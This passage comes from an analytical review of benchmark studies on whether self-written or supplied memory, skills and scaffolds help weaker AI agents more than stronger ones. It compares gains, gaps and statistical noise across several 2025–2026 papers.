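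But the weak model's rescue rate of 0.1 could also be 0.8 × 0.125, which would mean that its notes are already good but it applies only one lesson in eight. Perfect notes would then raise its rescue rate only to 0.125 and its gain to 10 points. To overtake the middle model's gain of 20, it would need a rescue rate above 0.25.

It is unclear which case is more realistic. *DuoMem* (2026) finds that supplied memory helps most when models write poor memories themselves, and that the benefit shrinks for Qwen3-14B and larger models. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, had seven models write updates for the same agents and found that the choice of writing model changed scores by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the most effective updates for SkillsBench.

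This result challenges the idea that weak models write bad lessons, but only to a limited extent. The gains were small, so 3.1 points could be a large share of them. On SkillsBench, Qwen3.5-9B's updates added 3.8 points and Qwen3-235B's added 1.5. Also, the agents reading the updates were Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B, and a capable model may be able to use a poorly written note that a weak model could not.

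### What each view predicts

| | Substitute | Complement | Middle peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain in points | Weakest model | Strongest model, unless it is near 100% | A model in between |
| Rescue rate q as ability rises | Flat or falling | Rising | Rising at first, then rising or falling |
| Harder tasks | Weakest model still gains most | Strongest model's lead in gains grows | Peak moves to a stronger model |
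| Better author | Helps weak models most, though their own notes also help | Helps weak models only if they can apply the notes | Peak moves to a weaker model |

The substitute view is weakened if weak models with plenty of headroom gain less than stronger ones. The 432 runs in *It's Not the Capability* (2026) contradicted a stricter version of this view, that stronger models always need less structure from their scaffolds. The complement view is weakened if strong models have headroom left but still gain little, as Opus 4.6 did on SWE-bench Verified.

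Testing for a middle peak requires at least three models, and preferably benchmarks of different difficulty. Lin and colleagues' data provide weak evidence of the predicted shift. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained the most, from a starting score of 20.7%. On SkillsBench, where no model started above 26%, the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, at 15.1 points. However, Qwen3-235B gained only 1.1 points on SkillsBench, less than the weaker Qwen3-32B, so the pattern there is uneven.

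## Experiments on memory that agents write for themselves

The weakest model in a trial should gain most from its own notes if memory substitutes for ability, and the strongest should gain most if memory complements it. IBM's AppWorld study is a useful first test because its models initially completed between 40% and 92% of tasks, and each used only lessons from its own attempts.

### IBM's trial on AppWorld

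Jayaram and colleagues used the same model to run the agent, extract the lessons and merge them into guidelines, so a weak agent's lessons were also extracted and merged by a weak model. The lessons came from AppWorld's training and development tasks, which were separate from the 168 test tasks. Most results come from single runs.

Five models worked with every guideline they had written, a rule the team set before the test.

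| Model | Guidelines | Without memory | With memory | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 207 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 2.9 | 38% |
| GLM-5 | 72 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 191 | 79.8 | 89.3 | 9.5 | 47% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 1.2 | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 199 | 39.9 | 51.2 | 11.3 | 19% |

Gemma's scores are for 164 of the tasks. A sixth model, Claude Opus 4.6, was given only a compressed list of 12 guidelines, and its score rose from 90.5% to 94.6%.

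The weakest model, gpt-oss, gained the most points, as the substitute view predicts, but the second weakest, Gemma, gained almost nothing. Jayaram and colleagues describe Gemma as too weak to apply its memory, which is hard to accept because gpt-oss started 23 points lower and gained nine times as much. They describe GLM-5 as saturated, yet GPT-5.5 started higher and still improved.

The number of guidelines each model wrote fits these results better than its starting score does. The two models that gained little or nothing wrote 72 and 87 guidelines, while the other three wrote about 200 each. GLM-5 and Gemma may have taken fewer useful notes. How a model takes notes may matter as much as its general ability, though five models are too few to settle this, and Opus improved with only 12 guidelines.

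### What happened to the gaps

Since the gains don't follow the starting scores, the answer depends on which two models are compared.

| Pair | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek | 12.5 → 5.9 | 1.11 → 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss | 52.4 → 44.0 | 2.89 → 2.94 |
| DeepSeek and gpt-oss | 39.9 → 38.1 | 1.78 → 2.07 |
| DeepSeek and Gemma | 16.4 → 24.7 | 0.82 → 1.52 |
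| Gemma and gpt-oss | 23.5 → 13.4 | 0.96 → 0.55 |

The gap between DeepSeek and gpt-oss narrows slightly in percentage points but widens in log-odds. DeepSeek extends its lead over Gemma on both scales, while gpt-oss gains on Gemma on both. DeepSeek also gains on GPT-5.5 on both scales, so the ceiling on percentages doesn't fully explain why that gap narrows. DeepSeek overtakes GLM-5, but by only three tasks.

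When the team reran the same DeepSeek configuration, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed outcome, although the total hardly moved. If each of those tasks was equally likely to change in either direction by chance, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 5.7 tasks, or 3.4 points. A change in the gap between two models combines one such difference from each model, so its standard deviation is about 4.8 points if other models vary as much between runs as DeepSeek.

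By that estimate, the gains of DeepSeek (16 tasks) and gpt-oss (19 tasks) are probably real. The changes in the gaps are much less certain. DeepSeek's 8.3-point move away from Gemma is about 1.7 standard deviations, and only the narrowing between Gemma and gpt-oss exceeds two. With this many pairs, one change that large would not be surprising by chance.

### Fewer notes for the weaker model

Of the two models with the largest gains, DeepSeek did best with all of its guidelines and gpt-oss did best with a small selection. DeepSeek scored 82.7% with 12 guidelines, 85.7% with 47 and 89.3% with all 191. gpt-oss scored 53.6% with a core of 24 guidelines and 55.4% with about 29 that the scaffold selected for each task, but only 51.2% with all 199. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model, and that too many of its own notes can make a weak model perform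 worse.

With its selected guidelines, gpt-oss comes within 33.9 points of DeepSeek instead of 38.1. In log-odds the gap is 1.90, still wider than the original 1.78. The comparison is also flattering, because the team had used up its development tasks writing the lessons and so compared configurations on the test tasks, four configurations for gpt-oss and five for DeepSeek. The 55.4% for gpt-oss is the average of two runs of the winning configuration. It beats the full set by seven tasks, and the team's threshold for noise is about five. It is plausible that weak models need shorter notes, but the evidence here is a difference of a few tasks on one model.

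### Easy tasks, hard tasks and whole scenarios

These are the scores at each AppWorld difficulty level for DeepSeek with all its guidelines and for gpt-oss with its selected ones (the first of its two runs).

| Difficulty | DeepSeek | gpt-oss | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93.0 → 94.7 | 66.7 → 82.5 | 26.3 → 12.2 |
| Medium | 81.2 → 97.9 | 35.4 → 56.2 | 45.8 → 41.7 |
| Hard | 66.7 → 77.8 | 19.1 → 31.8 | 47.6 → 46.0 |

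The gap narrowed mostly on easy tasks, where DeepSeek had only four failures to fix. On medium tasks, gpt-oss gained more points than DeepSeek, but DeepSeek ended with only one failure out of 48.

On AppWorld's more difficult test set, Opus 4.6 gained 22 points on easy tasks, 6 on medium and 10 on hard. This fits poorly with Jayaram and colleagues' claim that capable models gain most on medium tasks. Their claim that hard tasks are a ceiling for the weak model is also doubtful, because gpt-oss gained 12.7 points on hard tasks in the standard test, slightly more than DeepSeek.

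The claim about a ceiling makes more sense on AppWorld's stricter measure. AppWorld groups tasks into scenarios of three variants, and an agent completes a scenario only if it passes all three. On hard scenarios, gpt-oss went from 4.8% to 9.5%, which is one extra scenario, while DeepSeek went from 47.6% to 66.7%. With all guidelines, the gap in completed scenarios across all difficulties grew from 42.9 to 48.3 points, even though the gap in completed tasks shrank. That increase amounts to three scenarios, but it is what one would expect if memory helps a weak model succeed sometimes and a stronger one succeed consistently.

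The harder test set also gives strong models room to improve. On it, DeepSeek rose from 60.4% to 72.9% and Opus from about 73% to about 83%. Opus gained only four points on the standard test, so that smaller gain is at least partly due to having few failures left to fix.

IBM also tested the same kind of memory in repeated runs of CUGA, its multi-agent assistant. GLM-5.3-Flash's score rose from 87.8% to 93.2% and the weaker GPT-4.1's from 71.0% to 72.4%, so the gap between them grew by four points. GPT-4.1's gain is within the noise, but GLM-5.3-Flash's is more convincing because both of its runs with memory beat both runs without it.

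### ReMe and models of one family

The models in IBM's study come from different companies and differ in far more than strength. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) avoids many of these differences by testing its memory system, ReMe, with three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.

1. The agent attempts each practice task eight times, and a model compares the best attempt with the worst.
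2. The model writes down what made the difference, along with a description of when the advice applies. A judge model discards weak entries.
3. For a new task, the scaffold retrieves the five most relevant entries and can have a model rewrite them to fit.
4. As the test proceeds, the scaffold adds lessons from successes and deletes entries that the agent has retrieved at least five times with success in no more than half of those tasks.

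In the experiments with ReMe, the same model acts and writes the lessons. The paper's headline result is that Qwen3-8B with ReMe beats Qwen3-14B without it on AppWorld and BFCL-V3, which checks whether models call the right software functions over several turns. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the smaller model solves slightly more tasks at least once in four attempts (55.0% to 54.7%) but has a slightly lower average success rate (34.9% to 35.6%). The result is clearer at the next size up, where Qwen3-14B with ReMe has an average success rate of 44.7% and Qwen3-32B without it 40.9%. Cao and colleagues conclude that memory can "significantly narrow the performance gap across model scales".

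But the 32B model scores 49.1% when it uses ReMe too, so ReMe narrows its lead over the 14B model only from 5.3 points to 4.4.

| Model | BFCL-V3 | AppWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.3 → 45.2 | 15.0 → 24.7 | 27.7 → 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.7 → 55.0 | 22.6 → 34.3 | 35.6 → 44.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.6 → 56.2 | 27.2 → 42.0 | 40.9 → 49.1 |

The gap between the largest and smallest model barely changes on average, from 13.2 points to 14.2, but the two benchmarks show opposite changes. On BFCL-V3, the gap narrows from 14.2 points to 11.0, because the 32B model gains less than two points despite failing almost half the tasks. On AppWorld, it widens from 12.3 points to 17.3. The AppWorld gap is almost unchanged in log-odds (0.75 to 0.79), because all three models start with low scores and the largest moves into a range where the same change in log-odds adds more percentage points.

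In a simpler version, where the memory stays fixed during the test, the three models gain 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9 points. Model size therefore makes almost no difference to the benefit of fixed notes, but the gains differ when the agents update their memory during the test.

Cao and colleagues also ran ReMe on BFCL-V3 with six other models, whose scores without memory ranged from 48.3% (GPT-4.1) to 68.0% (GLM-4.7). All six improved, by 4.3 to 8.8 points, with GPT-4.1 gaining 6.4 and GLM-4.7 gaining 5.8. The correlation between starting score and gain is 0.02. ReMe's results therefore show no general tendency for self-written memory to help weaker models more.

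### Evo-Memory and the choice of baseline

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) turned ten existing datasets into streams of tasks, so that an agent could build up memory as it worked through them. After each task, the agent learned whether its answer was correct. The team compared more than ten memory methods, including two of its own, ExpRAG and ReMem. ExpRAG retrieves similar past tasks and shows them to the model. ReMem extends a ReAct loop so that the model can prune and reorganise the retrieved memories as well as think and act.

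The average success rates of two Claude models on the interactive tasks (household chores, navigation, science experiments and planning puzzles) are less clear-cut than the paper's claim that "Smaller models benefit most".

| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| "History" baseline | 49 | 24 | 25 |
| ReAct | 57 | 27 | 30 |
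| ReMem | 78 | 51 | 27 |

ReMem more than quadruples the gap between Sonnet and Haiku relative to the plain baseline. It widens the gap by two points relative to History, which the team uses for most of its charts, and narrows it by three relative to ReAct. ReAct is the best comparison because ReMem is a ReAct loop with memory added. Both models gain over 20 points over ReAct, and the change in the gap is small. The gap grows so much relative to the plain baseline mostly because Sonnet benefits far more than Haiku from the loop itself.

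Which of the two Gemini models is stronger depends on the method. With ReAct, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeds at 32% of the interactive tasks and the nominally stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 22%. With the History baseline, Pro leads by 36% to 30%. With ReMem, both reach 50%. ReMem therefore closes a 10-point lead for Flash if the comparison is with ReAct, or a 6-point lead for Pro if it is with History.

Evo-Memory also tests Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which a model maintains a sheet of reusable strategies. One version carries a cumulative sheet from task to task, and the other retrieves past examples and uses them to write a sheet for each new task. On the interactive tasks, all four models scored within about a point of their History scores with either version.

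The memory often lowered scores on exam questions, and it lowered the weaker model's more. With the cumulative sheet, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 75% to 69% in philosophy, while the smaller Flash-Lite fell from 60% to 32%, so the gap between them grew from 15 points to 37.

### AgentStream and agents that mark their own work

Both ReMe and Evo-Memory depend on someone telling the agent whether it succeeded. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) removed this feedback, so its agents had to judge their own attempts from what happened during the task, such as an error message, and from their own reflections.

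The study tests five methods with each of three recent models on 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, in three random orders. It also varies how the tasks arrive. An agent may start each benchmark with an empty memory, work through all six in order with one memory, or receive tasks from all six shuffled together.

One of the methods is ACE, the rival system in IBM's study. After the agent attempts a task, a reflection step extracts lessons from the attempt, and a curation step adds them to a "playbook" that ACE puts in the prompt. The lessons are added in small increments so that a model doesn't rewrite the whole document and lose detail each time. A-Mem stores linked notes, ReasoningBank stores reasoning strategies, and AutoSkill stores skills, and all three retrieve only what seems relevant. The fifth method revises the system prompt, skills and memory together.

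These are the average scores over the six benchmarks and three kinds of stream.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gap, GPT-5.4 to Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 45.8 | 56.6 | 63.9 | 18.1 |
| ACE | 44.6 | 59.8 | 65.2 | 20.6 |
| A-Mem | 48.8 | 57.8 | 65.6 | 16.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 44.7 | 59.4 | 65.3 | 20.6 |
| AutoSkill | 43.5 | 58.8 | 64.9 | 21.4 |
| Combined method | 44.5 | 59.2 | 64.7 | 20.2 |

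Four of the five methods make GPT-5.4 worse. Of the 45 combinations of model, method and stream, 14 score below the baseline, and 11 of those are GPT-5.4's. Averaged over the methods, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus grows from 18.1 points to 19.9. Gemini, which scores between the two, gains about twice as much as Opus.

This looks like the middle peak that theory allows for, and Yan and colleagues offer a similar explanation. When an agent fails often, its memory fills with failed attempts that it can't learn much from, while an agent that already succeeds at most tasks has little left to gain.

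The scores on individual benchmarks don't fit that explanation well. On AppWorld, GPT-5.4 was the best of the three without memory, with 44.6% against 41.8% for Gemini and 41.2% for Opus. With memory, it got worse in all 15 combinations of method and stream, while Opus improved in 14. A low success rate can't explain this decline, because GPT-5.4 started with the highest rate. GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini on three of the six benchmarks, and its average was lowered a lot by a score of 2% on a set of expert academic questions, where the others scored 52% and 38%. So AgentStream's "weakest" model may be better described as one that writes or uses notes badly in this scaffold. Yan and colleagues caution that their ranking of the models applies only to their set-up.

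Only A-Mem narrows the gap, and that result also deserves some suspicion. About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's three-point gain comes from one benchmark of 50 simulated telecom support conversations. GPT-5.4's scores on that benchmark were unstable, with a standard deviation of 36 points between orderings in one type of stream.

IBM's figures for ACE cover different models. As described earlier, ACE added 8.4 points for DeepSeek in ACE's own agent. With gpt-oss, ACE reached 54.8%, about the same as IBM's selected guidelines, but used nearly seven times as many tokens. Jayaram and colleagues give no score for gpt-oss in ACE's agent without memory, so we can't tell from these figures whether ACE narrowed or widened the gap.

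### A scratchpad that never helped

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports the most negative result. It tested ten open models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, three times each, with a plain ReAct loop and with a memory scaffold. The memory scaffold improved no model's score on tasks that would take a person more than half an hour.

The score gives partial credit for completed subtasks. Kimi K2.5 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model fell from 0.71 to 0.58. The scores of the two strongest models changed less, with DeepSeek V3 going from 0.90 to 0.87 and MiniMax M2.5 staying at 0.88. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had little room to fall and went from 0.09 to 0.07.

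Khanal and colleagues suggest that mid-ability models lose the most because they are capable enough to use the memory but not to handle the overhead of using it. Two of the largest losses, those of the Mistral model and Qwen3 30B, fit this explanation. The largest loss does not, because it was Kimi K2.5's, and that model is among the three best in the study.

The memory in this study also differs from IBM's guidelines in that it is a scratchpad for a single task. The agent can call a tool to save a note, and the scaffold repeats all saved notes in the prompt on every later turn. Nothing carries over to the next task, so the agent can't learn from experience and can only remind itself of what it has seen, much of which is still in its context. The study is good evidence against adding a scratchpad by default, but it has little bearing on whether lessons from past tasks help.

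### When the better model gets worse

Qwen3 32B scored 0.59 both with and without the scratchpad. Its gap to Kimi still shrank from 0.26 to 0.12, because Kimi scored lower with the scratchpad. A chart of the gaps alone would wrongly suggest that the scratchpad helped Qwen3 32B catch up.

The same thing happens in Cao and colleagues' comparison of ReMe with LangMem, a memory module from the company behind LangGraph. LangMem narrows the gap between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B from 13.2 points to 10.6, more than ReMe does, but almost entirely because the 32B model's score falls by 2.5 points. The 8B model gains only 0.1.

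Memory can harm a strong model by replacing correct behavior with a worse rule, as IBM's faulty pagination guideline did, or by taking up steps and context that the model was using well. A gap that narrows this way doesn't help someone choosing a cheap model, because that model is no better than before. Any claim that memory narrowed a gap should therefore include the change in each model's score.

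### Feedback

The studies disagree partly because their agents had different ways of knowing whether they had succeeded. IBM's agents learned from practice tasks that gave reliable feedback, and none of the five models that used all their guidelines got worse. AgentStream's agents judged their own success, and one model got worse with most methods. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute their results to feedback alone, but single studies also provide evidence that feedback matters.

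Cao and colleagues also tried saving lessons from every new attempt instead of only the successful ones. Qwen3-8B then scored 40.8% on BFCL-V3, compared with 44.3% when it saved lessons only from successes and 40.3% without memory. Almost all of the benefit therefore depended on filtering out failures. They did not report this comparison for the larger models.

In a separate test on household chores and science experiments, Wei and colleagues let two models keep failed attempts in memory along with successful ones. On these tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 18 points with ReAct and no long-term memory. With ReMem and a memory of only successes, the lead is 15 points. Including failures raises it to 27, because Sonnet improves slightly while Flash drops from 62% to 54%. With ExpRAG, including failures widens the lead from 4 points to 14.

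This is the clearest sign in these studies that the same memory system can narrow or widen a gap depending on what goes into it. A strong model can apparently work out what to ignore in a messy memory, so a clean memory helps a weak model more. This pattern doesn't always hold, though. With a method that shows only the most recent attempts, Sonnet's lead over Flash shrank from 12.5 points to 7.5 when failures were included, because Sonnet's score fell more.

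### Format and task length

The format of the memory strongly affects whether it helps, but its effect on the gap is less clear. In AgentStream, ACE does well when each benchmark has its own playbook and badly when tasks from all six benchmarks are mixed, presumably because advice about phone support ends up in the prompt for a coding task. In the mixture, Opus falls from 67.0% to 61.9% and GPT-5.4 from 47.1% to 42.4%, so the gap between them hardly changes. ReasoningBank, which retrieves only a few relevant items, does slightly better in the mixture with all three models.

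Memory can help with long tasks. The largest gains in Evo-Memory came on interactive tasks that take many steps, and ReMem cut the average number of steps for household chores from 22.6 to 11.5. Similarity between tasks seems to matter more than length. Wei and colleagues measured how similar the tasks within each dataset were and found that this correlated with ReMem's gain over the History baseline, at 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Household chores resemble each other, so a solution to one is a good guide to the next, but most graduate-level science questions have little in common.

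### Budget

Memory adds tokens to the prompt at every step. In IBM's trial, DeepSeek used 148,000 tokens per task without memory and 263,000 with all its guidelines, although it took about the same number of steps. For gpt-oss, the full set of guidelines raised the average from 110,000 tokens to 166,000, while the selected guidelines raised it only to 116,000.

Khanal and colleagues ended any attempt that used more than 120,000 input tokens, and also capped the number of steps. Saving a note used a step, and the scaffold sent the growing scratchpad again each turn. They reasonably attribute the losses on long tasks to this overhead, but they didn't test that explanation by rerunning the tasks with looser limits.

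A cap like theirs would also change IBM's results. The average gpt-oss run would exceed it with all guidelines but just fit with selected ones. DeepSeek would exceed it even without memory, so the stronger model would lose most of its advantage for reasons unrelated to how well it learns.

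## Experiments on memory and skills supplied from outside

A model that gains little from its own notes may have written poor notes or failed to use good ones. Either could explain why Gemma barely improved in IBM's trial. Giving such a model notes by a better author helps to distinguish the two explanations, because a gain would suggest that the model's own notes were the problem.

To judge the gap, though, the stronger model needs the same notes, and some studies give them only to the weaker one.

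### Routines from a stronger model

*Exploring the Pre-conditions for Memory-Learning Agents*, a 2025 workshop paper, tests Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts reusable routines from past web-navigation attempts. Open models from the Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families gained very little from routines they had extracted themselves, but their success rose by 64–87% when they used routines extracted by a GPT model. These increases are presumably relative to each model's own rate, so a model that completed 20% of its tasks would then complete 33–37%.

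The open models could therefore follow routines that they couldn't write. GPT's routines may have been better because GPT is better at identifying the reusable part of an attempt, or because it had more successful attempts to draw on.

To make the writing easier, the paper also had models extract finer-grained routines and add them to memory in stages. This cut computation by 58% but barely changed success.

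Lin and colleagues found that the choice of writing model made little difference when the reading model was fairly capable. It may matter mainly for weak reading models.

These results don't show how the gap changes, because the abstract gives no score for GPT using its own routines. GPT could have gained as much as the open models did.

### A bank of successful runs

Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026), in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*, tested stronger models with the same memory. Their agents prepare sandwiches and burgers in a simulated kitchen called Robotouille and must do the steps in the right order, such as cutting the lettuce before assembling the sandwich. The scaffold, GiG, stores each situation as a graph of objects and their relations, such as "cheese on top of table".

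The memory is a bank of 50 successful runs by Qwen3-235B. At each step, GiG finds the stored situation most like the current one and, if the match is close enough, shows the model what Qwen3-235B did next. The baseline is GiG without the bank. Scores are percentages of tasks completed.

| Model | Synchronous kitchen | Asynchronous kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93 → 97 | 72 → 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 → 88 | 59 → 86 |
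| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 → 90 | 66 → 66 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27 → 42 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 → 26 | – |

In the synchronous kitchen, the small Qwen model gained 15 points and the small Gemini model gained 7, while the large models changed little. The gap between the two Qwen models fell from 66 points to 55, but in log-odds it grew slightly, from 3.6 to 3.8, because the large model's failure rate fell from 7% to 3%. The gap between the Gemini models narrowed by nine points, two of which came from the stronger model getting worse, and it also narrowed in log-odds.

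In the harder, asynchronous kitchen, some actions take time, so a good agent cuts lettuce while the patty cooks. The large models failed more often there, which left them more room to improve. DeepSeek-R1 gained 27 points from another model's experience, far more than either small model gained in the synchronous kitchen. The large models' gains in the synchronous kitchen were therefore small because they had little room to improve, at least for DeepSeek and Qwen. The team reports no asynchronous results for the small models.

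The bank also had limits for the small models. With or without it, they never completed the last two of the ten synchronous recipes.

### A strong model redesigns the memory

A stronger model can also improve the memory system itself. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOMEM*, gave Qwen2.5-32B a folder of files in which to keep notes while it played three long games, and had Claude Opus 4.6 improve the arrangement:

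1. The Qwen agent plays several games, reading and writing its files as it goes.
2. Opus reads the complete records, which can run to thousands of steps, and looks for places where the memory let the agent down.
3. Opus rewrites the scaffold, including its code, prompts and file formats.
4. The new version plays the same games, and the team keeps it only if the average score improves.

In NetHack, a hard dungeon game, Opus found that the agent kept adding the same squares to its map file thousands of times, burying useful entries among the duplicates. Opus added a command that overwrites a square's old entry, made the scaffold update the inventory automatically, and supplied a strategy file with instructions to find the stairs and go down.

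The rewritten scaffold raised the agent's progress from 25.0% to 47.3% in Crafter (a survival game), from 7.5% to 27.5% in MiniHack (a set of short puzzles and quests), and from 0.4% to 1.6% in NetHack. A second stage trained a copy of the model to manage its memory, which raised the scores to 51.4%, 30.0% and 1.9%. That stage changed the model's weights, so only the first set of gains is due to scaffolding.

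Wu and colleagues compare the result with Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 49.5%, 27.5% and 2.0% on the public leaderboard for these games, and conclude that memory can substantially close the gap between open and frontier models. But Opus 4.5 and the other leaderboard models played without the new memory. The study shows that a 32B model with a carefully designed memory can match a much stronger model in a standard scaffold. It doesn't show how far Opus 4.5 would get with a map that doesn't fill up with duplicates, which might well be further than Qwen.

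The samples are also small, with ten episodes of Crafter and five of NetHack. On MiniHack, the Qwen agent and Opus 4.5 both scored 27.5%, each with a standard error of 7 points, so one could still be better than the other.

### Scaffolds built by one model for another

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, give a stronger "builder" model 195 questions with answers and have it write the whole program around a weaker "target" model. The program can contain prompts, checks, worked examples or code that answers questions directly. They then run it on 3,900 questions from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want. A typical question asks where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were out of the room.

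GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 when asked the questions directly. With scaffolds from 11 builder configurations, it averaged 0.763 over 57 runs, and every run beat the baseline. The best scaffold, built by GPT-5.5, reached 0.912.

Many of the scaffolded runs beat the larger GPT-5.4, which scored 0.619 without a scaffold. The team never tested GPT-5.4 with a scaffold, nor GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, two of the strongest builders. It did test a stronger target than GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Five builders each made scaffolds for both targets, and the team also ran both in a human-designed scaffold.

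| Scaffold | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.488 | 0.761 | 0.273 |
| Built by the same five models | 0.750 | 0.871 | 0.121 |
| Designed by people | 0.939 | 0.941 | 0.002 |

This is strong evidence that these scaffolds narrow the gap. The automatic scaffolds reduced it by more than half in points and from 1.21 to 0.81 in log-odds, and the human-designed scaffold nearly eliminated it.

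The two models differ less in the share of failures removed (51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini) than in points gained. Qian and colleagues call this pattern a headroom law, because a target model's gain on a benchmark had a correlation of 0.75 with how much it had left to gain there. Since the shares are so similar, the convergence in points doesn't show that the weaker model is better at using help.

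The scaffolds sometimes harmed Gemini, the stronger model. It did worse than with no scaffold in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, while GPT-5.4-mini never did. On questions about nested beliefs (what Anna thinks Ben thinks), Gemini fell from 0.82 to 0.77 and GPT-5.4-mini rose from 0.57 to 0.73, so Gemini's decline accounted for 0.05 of the 0.21 reduction in the gap.

Much of the improvement also came from taking work away from the model. Scaffolds that answered more of the questions with code or fixed rules scored higher (a correlation of 0.72). When code supplies the answer, it makes no difference which model the scaffold uses, as in the route-finding proof by Gai and colleagues. On one benchmark, where the answer usually depends on whether a character saw something happen, rules answered about 94% of the questions, but this did little to close the gap because both targets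 had started at about 0.50. The narrowing came from the other three benchmarks, where rules answered between a third and a half of the questions.

GPT-5.4-mini could also build scaffolds for itself. These added 0.19 on average, about half as much as GPT-5.5's scaffolds (0.39). The difference between the two models' scaffolds is much smaller than in the web-navigation study, perhaps because even a weak model could use the labelled questions to check whether a draft scaffold worked.

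### How SkillsBench isolates a skill's effect

SkillsBench tests human-written skills on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each task has a fixed set of files, an instruction and an automatic checker. An agent tries each task three times with the instruction alone and three times with a folder of skills added. Every attempt starts in a fresh copy of the same environment, so the skills are the only planned difference. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold, for a total of 9,396 attempts.

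The instructions never name a skill, so the agent has to find the right one. Reviewers also rejected skills that gave away an answer, for instance by including the expected output. A skill should teach a method that works for a whole class of tasks. In one task, the agent has to identify which river stations on a list are at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents mostly made up their own thresholds, and 1.9% of attempts succeeded. With a skill that names the statistical distribution American government hydrologists use and the functions that fit it, 68.5% succeeded.

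On average, skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 configurations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6), where models probably already know the standard procedures.

These averages overstate how much skills help in general, because the team chose skills from the best quarter of those available and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even so, 13 of the 87 tasks went slightly worse with skills, often because a skill prescribed a complicated method where a simple one would have worked.

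The paper also reports that small models with skills can match larger models without them. For example, MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of the time with skills, and GLM 5.1 passed 32.7% of the time without them. But GLM 5.1 reached 58.4% with skills, and its lead over MiniMax M2.7 grew from 14.6 points when neither model had skills to 23.5 points when both did.

### One weak model decides the verdict

Fifteen of the 18 configurations use OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, and the other three use scaffolds made by the models' developers. Comparing only the OpenHands results keeps the scaffold constant.

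| Model in OpenHands | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7 | 54.1 | 8.4 | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 48.2 | 7.1 | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8 | 52.8 | 19.0 | 28.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5 | 47.2 | 13.6 | 20.5% |
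| Kimi K2.6 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 20.6 | 31.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9 | 41.4 | 11.5 | 16.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 29.7 | 53.0 | 23.3 | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.5 | 44.7 | 17.2 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9 | 50.1 | 23.2 | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 22.8 | 41.7 | 18.8 | 24.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1 | 34.9 | 16.8 | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 4.9% |

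One way to ask whether skills bring these models together is to compare the standard deviation of the two columns of scores.

1. The average is 32.3 without skills and 48.1 with them.
2. Subtract the average from each score, square the result and add up the squares. The totals are 1,349 and 1,677.
3. Divide each total by 14, one less than the number of models, and take the square root. The standard deviations are 9.8 and 10.9.

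By this measure, skills widened the gaps, but nearly half of the second total comes from one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It starts 16 points below the average and ends 28 points below it, and squaring gives that distance a large weight. With Flash Lite excluded, the standard deviation falls from 9.0 without skills to 8.0 with them, and skills seem to have narrowed the gaps.

Other measures also depend on whether Flash Lite is included. The gap between the best and worst models grows from 35.5 to 47.2 points with it but shrinks from 33.4 to 32.4 points without it. The standard deviation in log-odds barely changes with Flash Lite (0.47 to 0.48) but clearly falls without it (0.42 to 0.33).

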